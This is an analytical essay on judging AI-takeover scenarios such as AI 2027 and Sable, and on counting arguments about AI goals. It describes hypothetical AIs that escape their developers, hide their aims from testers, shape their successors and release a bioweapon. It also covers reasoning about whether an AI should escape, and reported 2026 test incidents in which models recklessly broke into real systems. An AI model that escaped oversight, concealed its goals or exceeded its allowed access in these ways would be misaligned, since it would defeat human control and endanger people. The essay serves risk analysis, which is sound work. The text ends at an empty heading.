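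The project's stated goal is "predictive accuracy", though it presents the story as one of many possible futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Lawfare that this future seemed the most likely one to the team but that the real one would probably differ in many ways. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group's role-playing exercise based on the scenario starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The takeover happens entirely after that point, so even the team treats it as much less certain.

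Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As summarized in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), an AI called Sable gets around its safety measures, secretly copies itself out of the company that built it, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it becomes a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, because they are confident about the outcome but not about this route to it.

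In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued more narrowly that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up bases where nobody could shut them down. Karnofsky left the question of why they would want to do this for another essay, so this one describes how AI systems could win a conflict but doesn't forecast that one will happen.

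Andrew Critch described a takeover without a villain in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies automate their management and engineering, and the automated companies trade mostly with one another. They become too fast and complicated for people to oversee, and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to switch them off. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch retold the story with different jobs automated first, to show that the outcome doesn't depend on the order.

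A reader should judge each account by its own claims. A wrong date counts against a forecast but not against Karnofsky's argument, which fails only if the copies couldn't do what he says. Some scenarios aren't presented as likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a proposal for what people should do, so showing that governments probably won't follow it would not prove it wrong.

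### Why a story can seem likelier than it is

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. A reader who finds every step believable may not notice that the whole scenario is unlikely.

People often judge a scenario more probable when it has more detail, although adding detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The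 second event can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the suspension of relations. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 percent. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

If the analysts who read about Poland hadn't already thought of an invasion, though, the question showed them a real route to a break in relations and gave them reason to raise their estimate of a break by any route. In the same way, AI 2027 can reasonably raise a reader's credence in an AI takeover if it describes a route the reader had overlooked. The reader makes a mistake only if they give that story a higher credence than a takeover by any route.

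Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, discussed this trade-off in a podcast episode, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but knew that many of the details were unlikely. For example, they had to give their AI systems a particular goal, and Lifland recalled giving the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

Lifland also explained why choosing the most likely event at every point would not make a story realistic. If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a scenario written this way would contain nothing strange. But over three years, the chance of at least one strange event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. A critic who says that a particular bizarre event in a scenario won't happen is probably right, but would probably be wrong to expect a future with no bizarre events.

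### When steps or routes share a cause

Each added step makes a takeover scenario less probable, but the overall probability of a takeover rises with the number of routes that could lead to one. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A critic may therefore be right that every published scenario is improbable but wrong to conclude that a takeover is improbable.

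Both calculations change if the steps or routes depend on one another. Suppose someone gives each of six steps an 80 percent chance without considering the others. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 26 percent. But they may have a common cause, such as AI becoming much more capable than people at almost everything. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that this happens, and that each step has a 95 percent chance if it does and a 35 percent chance if it doesn't. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of all six is now about 55 percent.

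When several routes to takeover depend on the same condition, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if the routes were independent and each just as likely. Suppose three routes each work only if AI systems can hide their aims from the people testing them. If there is a 12.5 percent chance that they can, and each route would then have an independent 80 percent chance of success, each has a 10 percent chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 12.4 percent, because all three fail if the AI systems can't hide their aims.

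This matters for the published scenarios because they share several assumptions. Agent-4 and Sable escape correction in different ways, but both have aims that their developers failed to control. Evidence that developers can control a model's aims would make both stories less likely. It would affect Critch's story less, because the harm there comes mostly from competition between companies. Critch's story therefore adds more to the total probability than another story like Sable's would.

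### How extra stages can shrink an estimate

Someone who wants a low estimate can get one by dividing an outcome into many stages. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, published in August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. One result doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but Yudkowsky later cited the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

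Yudkowsky's complaint was partly that people don't update their estimates from one stage to the next. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than most people thought, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50 percent. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 percent, and they forget that a candidate who fails at one stage might still win some other way. Each of these mistakes lowers the final estimate.

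Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains the best-known estimate of this kind. Carlsmith divided a catastrophe before 2070 into six stages and gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. The product is about 5 percent. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 percent, so small errors in the same direction can more than double the result. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

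A low estimate with many stages can still be correct, because some outcomes require many things to happen. A reader should check whether each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, whether any stage rated at 80 percent should be at 99, and whether the list leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity would survive, and they describe four possibilities. The science needed to build powerful AI might prove too hard, people might ban dangerous AI, powerful AI might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable systems with harmful goals. Disaster requires all four to fail. They argue that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these survival stories.

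Whether the risk of disaster is significant depends on the threshold. If each of the four layers of protection has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. For a 1 percent chance of disaster, each layer would need about a 68 percent chance of working. That is optimistic, because a world that has failed to ban dangerous AI may also be bad at overseeing it, but it isn't absurd. The method can also suffer from the fallacy Yudkowsky described, since an optimist could lower the estimate by adding more layers. Cappelen and colleagues note that the result depends on whether the layers' weaknesses are independent.

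### Finding the steps a takeover needs

A good way to judge a scenario is to identify the steps its conclusion needs, ask whether something else could replace each one, and then look for evidence on the steps that remain. Giving every event a probability and multiplying is usually a mistake. After reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) similarly advise people to look less at the worst possible outcome and more at the conditions it assumes. They think nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Few of the papers they reviewed discussed infrastructure, politics or what people would do in response.

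The table applies the first two parts of the method to the ending of AI 2027 in which people lose.

| Event in the story | Does a takeover need it? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| China steals a model | No | Competition between American companies could also discourage a slowdown |
| AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | Only the high capability, not the speed | Slower progress, or a very large number of human-level copies |
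| Agent-4's aims conflict with people's, and nobody corrects them | Yes | Many other aims would do, but some conflict must remain |
| Agent-4 designs its successor to share its aims | No | Agent-4 could seek power itself |
| People hand over decisions to AI | Only some way of gaining control | Break-ins, or an alliance with a government |
| AI systems run their own industry | Only some way of keeping control | People who work for the AI systems willingly or under threat |
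| AI systems release a biological weapon | No | A takeover could leave people alive |

Some of these events seem essential but have alternatives. A hostile AI might not need to escape from its company first, for example, though people often assume it must, as Sable does. Lifland told AXRP that escaping would probably be a poor plan. An escaped AI would have few chips to run on, might get caught, and would fall behind the AI systems still inside the companies. One that stayed could influence its successors and wait for executives and officials to depend on it. Lifland allowed that an AI might still escape if it couldn't shape its successor and so had little to lose. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a story by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which an AI escapes by making it look as though China had stolen it.

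In the four remaining steps, AI has to become capable enough to defeat people, have aims that conflict with human control and that nobody corrects, gain control of important resources or decisions, and keep that control when people resist.

If a reader gives these steps probabilities of 70, 30, 50 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a takeover is about 6.3 percent. The 50 percent for gaining control could come from three independent routes: people handing over decisions (30 percent), break-ins (20 percent) and an alliance with a government (10 percent). If a critic proves that break-ins could never work, the other two routes still give a 37 percent chance of gaining control, and the total falls to about 4.7 percent. If a critic proves that developers will always correct an AI's aims, the total falls to zero, because nothing can replace that step.

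### What had happened by late 2026

Most of the new evidence is about the first step. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is large. The increase supports the early part of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research. It doesn't show that research would continue to speed up without people, because people still supervised the work.

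In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no planted weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. However, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence that AI can break into well-protected systems, which makes escape and theft more plausible, but much weaker evidence that AI could keep control of a system while its owners tried to remove it.

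Some models also broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests too, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

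These incidents are evidence about the second step. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models were trying to finish the tasks people had given them, whereas Agent-4 pursues a goal its developers don't share and hides it. Recklessness could still be dangerous in a more capable system, and it shows that training hadn't made the models respect an important limit. But the developers also found and published the problem, as someone who expects people to correct AI's aims would predict.

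There is little evidence that AI could complete the last two steps. Companies and governments use AI widely, but people can still overrule it or turn it off. No AI system runs the mines, chip factories and power stations it depends on, and none has kept control of an important institution while people tried to take it back. In AI 2027 these things happen between 2028 and 2030, so their absence in 2026 doesn't count against the scenario, though it leaves most of the takeover untested.

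In the example above, if the year's evidence raises the first probability from 70 to 90 percent, the chance of a takeover rises from 6.3 to 8.1 percent. Even complete certainty about capability would raise it only to 9 percent. A higher estimate requires evidence about the other steps. If the first probability is 90 percent and the second rises from 30 to 40 percent, the chance of a takeover becomes about 10.8 percent.

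### What early successes say about the ending

Because AI 2027 includes dates and numbers, people can check its early predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the story predicted. At that speed, according to a fuller version of the report, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and 22 as just emerging or not yet testable. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had thought the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

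This is a good record, and a reason to take AI 2027's next predictions about capability seriously. It is weaker evidence about whether people will lose control, because people who reject the scenario's ending expected much the same beginning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In November 2025, they and the AI 2027 team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and had found none. Both sides thought, for example, that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.

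Suppose AI 2027 had a 60 percent chance of a track record this good if AI will eventually take over, and a 50 percent chance if it won't. Someone who thought takeover was 10 percent likely before seeing the record should then raise that estimate to only about 12 percent.

Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, they were wrong by more than two years, because AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in September 2026. This is a bigger surprise for people who expect slow progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI improves fastest where it can practice cheaply and check its own results, as in chess. Mathematics also meets those conditions. Similar progress in a field that needs slow, expensive experiments would be stronger evidence against their view.

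### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. They argue that the effects of AI depend on power, and that intelligence is only one possible source of it. A brilliant AI could have almost no power if nobody had connected it to anything important.

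"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people will likely be slow to give AI power wherever mistakes could do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime, which found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its makers tested it but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop, partly because each improvement had to be safe on real roads before engineers could collect the data for the next one.

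The AI Futures Project answered the first point by citing a satirical paper, which argues by similar reasoning that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size might mean height, weight or volume. This is a good reply to anyone who says that superintelligence is meaningless because intelligence is hard to define. But it doesn't answer the point about power, because a pilot can steer a jumbo jet despite being smaller than it.

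The project's better reply is that how fast AI is adopted will depend on the boldest users, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. AI 2027 depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. AI companies already use their own newest models, and 51 percent of government employees in one survey said they used AI daily or several times a week. The project also disputes that AI must learn slowly from real-world experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the 20 years that self-driving cars needed can't be a fixed limit.

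These figures show that people consult AI readily, but a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment can still ignore the answer. Power passes to AI only when people can no longer overrule it or are afraid to. Lifland argues that competition will push them to that point, because a company or country that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. That is plausible, and researchers could look for signs of this by measuring how often officials reject an AI's advice and how well an agency works when it goes without AI for a week.

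Kraus also doubts that intelligence is enough for a takeover, because by the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of capable AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them might resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people won't know how to keep those agents on their side. Here too, the ways a takeover could be avoided share a cause. The other agents help people only if developers can control their aims, and if developers can do that, the superintelligence is less likely to be hostile.

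In a joint statement in Asterisk, both sides of the argument agree that current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centers, nuclear weapons and government decisions. If people kept to this as AI improved, it would block the main route to takeover in AI 2027, but it wouldn't stop an AI that gained control by breaking into those systems.

### Whether the details matter

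In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier objected that the book treats important details as though they made no difference. She wrote that "details matter" because slightly different takeover stories call for different research and laws. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips sold in 2024. Collier argued that this makes sense only if the danger comes from a single superintelligence that other AI systems can't monitor or resist.

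Collier's main example was fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go from less capable than people to far more capable very quickly. She said the book covers it in two sentences and doesn't defend it, although the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on fast takeoff. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that the book now supports them by citing the fact that companies train AI instead.

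Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story in which Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost. They also say in the book that the story could have included thousands of superhuman AI systems. Harms compared the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth. People would have useful experience with spacecraft but would still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because failure would kill everyone. Practice on weaker AI helps in the same way, but it isn't experience with an AI that can take over.

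Harms is right that a takeover doesn't need a fast takeoff, since slower progress can replace it in the table above. But replacing a step can change the probability of the steps that follow. Suppose the chance that developers fail to correct an AI's aims is 80 percent if progress is sudden and 40 percent if it is gradual. A gradual takeover is then possible but only half as likely as a sudden one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that disaster is nearly certain, so they need the chance of failure to be close to 100 percent in both cases. Collier is right that they need an argument about speed, or one that gradual progress would hardly help. Harms offers the second, saying that the problem is too hard and that people can't learn from the failures that matter most.

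Details also help people decide where to intervene. Kraus treats each obstacle that Sable overcomes as a place to stop it. Developers could pay more attention when a model starts to reason in a language they can't read, companies could make their models harder to steal, and laboratories could improve their security. If something else could easily replace the blocked step, such a measure would prevent only one version of the takeover. Better laboratory security would do nothing to stop an AI in Agent-4's position, which has most of the government relying on it before it harms anyone. Closely monitoring what models do inside the companies that develop them would help against both Sable and Agent-4.

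Kraus thinks the story is least realistic about how people behave. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, yet its developers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI laws. By late 2026, AI was already solving famous math problems, but government testers were examining leading models and California required large developers to publish safety plans. A scenario therefore has to include how people respond, even though these precautions might not be enough to stop a Sable.

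Dubber and Lazar complained that general arguments for catastrophe don't help people decide what to do, and they want concrete, evidence-based models of how AI could cause serious harm. Their own scenario, in which military AI cyber agents attack critical infrastructure, is much smaller than a takeover, but engineers can test each part of it. In mid-2025, AI still couldn't reliably coordinate a whole attack. Since then, the models in the UK AI Security Institute's test have carried out an entire break-in on a simulated network by themselves. A power company can act on that result now by testing its backups and manual controls, whatever its managers think about the chance of an AI takeover.

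## Arguments that count possibilities and leave out the process

A counting argument infers that an outcome is improbable, or nearly certain, from its share of all possible outcomes. This works for a lottery because the machine that mixes the balls is known to be equally likely to produce any combination. A player who has to match six numbers out of 49 has one chance in about 14 million because there are about that many combinations. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by the essayist Gyges, looks at cases where this reasoning doesn't work, including creationist arguments about proteins, a claimed proof that machine learning can't produce human-like intelligence, and the argument that advanced AI will almost certainly be hostile.

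### Proteins and a ten-dial lock

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things build them mostly from 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids therefore has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, and only a tiny share would do anything useful. Creationists conclude that evolution could not have produced the useful ones. They often quote odds such as one in 10⁷⁷ or one in 10¹⁵⁰, and they compare a protein assembling itself to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747.

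These odds would matter if evolution built each protein from scratch at random. Mutations are random, but harmful ones tend to die out and helpful ones tend to spread, so each generation starts from sequences that already work. Gyges says the creationist calculation is like arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

A combination lock shows how much difference the process makes. Suppose it has ten dials with 20 letters each, only one combination opens it, and someone spins the dials at random. If the lock gives no sign until all ten letters are right, opening it takes about 10 trillion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right letter, the person can leave that dial alone and move on to the next. Opening the lock then takes about 20 tries per dial, or 200 in all.

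| When the lock clicks | Average number of tries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only when all ten dials are right | About 10 trillion | About 325,000 years |
| When a group of five is right | 6.4 million | 74 days |
| When a pair is right | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| When a single dial is right | 200 | Just over 3 minutes |

Every row has the same number of possible combinations, so we can't use that number to work out how long the search will take. Behe's claim that some biological systems are irreducibly complex amounts to saying that they are like the first row. That is a claim about the process, so counting sequences can't support it.

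The lock doesn't prove that proteins evolved, either. The lock has one right answer, whereas evolution has no target, and natural selection favors a partly built protein only if it is already useful. Biologists have to compare a real protein with others to find out which row it resembles. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so although making the green one from nothing would be hopeless, making it from the red one takes only a few changes.

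Advocates of intelligent design also have a version of the argument that mentions the process. In *The Philosophy of Intelligent Design*, Dembski asked ChatGPT to defend the theory as a well-informed supporter would. ChatGPT wrote that intelligence is an adequate explanation for complex working arrangements, especially where the search space is vast and "the successful targets are isolated". Dembski commented that ChatGPT had absorbed arguments like those he and the philosopher Stephen Meyer had made.

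If working proteins were isolated, with nothing useful nearby, evolution would face the same problem as someone trying to open the lock in the first row. An argument that evolution couldn't find them therefore needs separate evidence that they are isolated. The two color-vision proteins aren't isolated from each other, which shows that working sequences can be rare without being hard to reach, though other proteins may differ.

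### From a share to a probability

Suppose N₁ possibilities would produce an outcome and N₂ would not. Let w₁ be the average chance that the process selects any one possibility of the first kind, and w₂ the average chance for the second kind. Then

odds on the outcome = (N₁/N₂) × (w₁/w₂).

A counting argument gives the first fraction and implicitly sets the second, w₁/w₂, to 1. That is correct for a lottery, but in evolution w₁/w₂ can be enormous, because a sequence close to one that already works is far more likely to arise than a sequence chosen at random.

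Computer scientists have proved theorems about the case where the second fraction really is 1. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready showed that any two optimization algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem, do equally well on average across all possible problems. Their results are called the No Free Lunch theorems, and similar theorems apply to prediction. Suppose a shop was open on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Half of the possible schedules that fit those three days have it open on Thursday and half have it closed, so no prediction method beats a coin toss on average across those schedules.

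But shopkeepers don't choose their schedules at random from all conceivable ones, so a person who guesses "open" will usually be right. Giving more weight to simple rules can account for this. One standard method halves a rule's weight for every extra binary digit needed to write it down, so a rule that is ten digits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. Gyges notes that mathematicians have proved that the No Free Lunch theorems don't hold under this weighting.

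### Dr. Ingenia's problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

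The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behavior as there is time for. Each one pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. Situations and behaviors are strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

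Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. A program that chose behaviors at random would pick a human-like one with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that probability by a margin of ε(n), which can be very small and can shrink as situations get more complex, provided it doesn't shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

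Van Rooij and colleagues made the other conditions easy too. The data contain no errors or bias, and a suitable program certainly exists. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and needs only a reasonable chance of success. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, real engineers face a harder one.

They prove that it is intractable by linking it to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or a 1, and must say whether a short, fast program can predict the 0 or 1 perfectly or no program of that length can do noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, under standard assumptions.

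Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat guessing, the first possibility would be true, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second would almost certainly be true. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

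Gyges calls this "basically a counting argument" and cites the paper's calculation that a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. That is a little unfair, because the calculation is only an illustration and the proof doesn't use it. But the proof has the same flaw as counting arguments, because it covers a huge range of possible data without accounting for what kind of data people produce.

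### Any data or human data

The proof's weak point is the source of the examples. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behavior, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a method that works on examples from almost any source. The paper's appendix describes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", meaning whatever pattern the examples follow. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard because its examples can follow very strange patterns, and a method could fail on those but still learn human behavior quickly.

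The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists have known roughly since the 1980s. Human behavior may still be a pattern that some fast method can learn, just as a locksmith may be able to open your front door even though no locksmith can open every possible lock.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much, because every step still holds if one replaces "human behavior" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labeled pictures. Yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would imply that no program can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a medium gray, a trivially easy task.

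The network succeeded partly because of its inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favor some patterns over others. Its design suited natural images, so it didn't have to search blindly among all possible ways of labeling them. Nobody knows whether an equally good bias exists for learning human behavior in general, but this proof doesn't rule one out, which it would have to do to establish impossibility.

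According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested it matters that the proof allows only patterns from which a computer can generate examples in a reasonable time. This restriction is too weak to help, because it still allows meaningless strings that no person would ever produce. It also allows the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure designed to scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can work backward from the result.

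A better defense would be that people can follow any procedure with pencil and paper, including a scrambling one, so human behavior contains patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy replies that people can't do much of this in their heads. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way, and the task becomes unnatural if the data leave it out. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but an AI's failure to do so wouldn't show that it lacked human-like intelligence.

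Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that existing AI systems already seem human-like. They answered that these systems are "decoys" that fail under rigorous testing, and that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. Some systems do fail harder tests. But if passing a test only shows that the test was too easy, no result could count against the claim that the systems are decoys. The answer also fits badly with the theorem, which only requires a program to do slightly better than chance. Phone autocorrect, for example, does much better than chance at guessing what people mean to type.

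They could reply that autocorrect deals only with simple situations, and that intractability is about how quickly the work grows as situations become more complex. This is correct, so no success at a fixed level of complexity can refute the theorem. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't show at what level of complexity machine learning will fail. Even if human behavior were intractable to learn in this sense, learning it might become infeasible only in situations far more complex than any that people face.

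In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either a basic assumption of computer science is wrong or humans are the result of an almost impossibly lucky accident. This is a good reason to doubt the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It applies less to Dr. Ingenia's problem, because evolution didn't produce people by copying examples of human behavior.

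In a 2026 article about AI and psychology, van Rooij restated the result and wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning produced human-level AI. The theorem doesn't support that prediction or its opposite, and Guerzhoy never claimed to have shown that human-like AI is possible. Someone who lowered their credence in human-level AI because of the proof should return to their earlier credence.

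Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is. But van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a fast method that provably finds it. That standard is too strict, since people are justifiably sure, without a proof, that a well-tested bridge will stand tomorrow.

Even if the proof were sound, it would show less about the limits of AI than the paper's abstract suggests, because Dr. Ingenia's task is to imitate people. A program could answer every question better than any human and still fail the task, if no human would give those answers. Stockfish, for example, wins at chess without playing like a person.

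### Dembski's oracle

Dembski has argued for design in biology and against the possibility of human-like AI. The account of his 2024 essays in Mind Matters' *William Dembski* contains no count of possibilities. In those essays, he argues that AI systems will collapse unless people keep supplying them with new information, because intelligence needs fresh insight from something outside the system, which he compares to an oracle.

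In both his argument about AI and the design argument, Dembski also holds that an unintelligent process can't produce something new and valuable by itself, so an intelligence must have supplied it. If a language model learns from its own writing and nothing removes the errors, they can build up from one generation to the next, much as Dembski expects. But if something reliably rejects the errors, what remains can be better than what the system started with. Natural selection improves living things this way even though mutations are random.

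In 2017 the chess program AlphaZero learned to play far better than any human without studying any human games. It played against itself, and the rules determined which side had won. Dembski could reply that people invented chess and wrote the rules, but they did that once and did not keep supplying new ideas. His worry is more reasonable for work that is hard to check, such as writing a good novel.

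### How many goals are hostile

Some people who forecast AI disaster argue by counting possible goals. They start from what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Gyges thinks the thesis is roughly right. It shows that a very intelligent AI could be hostile, but not how likely that is.

According to the counting argument, an advanced AI will probably have a goal that is bad for people, because vastly more possible goals are bad for people than good for them. Gyges traces this argument to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky about all the minds that a trillion bits could describe. There are about two to the trillionth power of these minds, and Yudkowsky wrote that any claim that at least one of them has a given property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to think that a hostile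 mind is possible, and it applies equally to a kind one.

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning random goals, would do nothing that people find worthwhile. This may well be true, but it applies only to random goals. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about AI that companies train. They write that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

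Gyges objects that nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. The nearest thing to a random pick is a neural network before training, and its output is noise. Developers usually start with a design similar to earlier ones, then adjust the network in small steps using data written mostly by people. The AI systems they could plausibly build are a tiny and unrepresentative part of Yudkowsky's space of possible minds, so what is common across the whole space reveals very little about them.

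This is a strong objection to the argument from counting alone, but Gyges goes too far in treating the count as the core of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution, which favored people who left many descendants and yet produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that training is more precise than evolution. Both arguments are about how a selection process shapes motives, so the two sides disagree about w₁/w₂, which a count leaves out.

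Training on human writing also gives limited reassurance, because a system can learn what people value without valuing it, as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Gyges accepts that many human values are bad for people and doesn't claim that AI is safe.

Gyges thinks these forecasters are inconsistent because they expect nearly all capable minds to seek power, which is a pattern in the space of minds, but don't look for patterns that would lead to good outcomes. This isn't a contradiction, because power is useful for almost any goal, and it is harder to think of a reason why almost any goal would make an AI kind. But forecasters do have to consider whether training is a reason to expect kindness.

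### Goals that training can't tell apart

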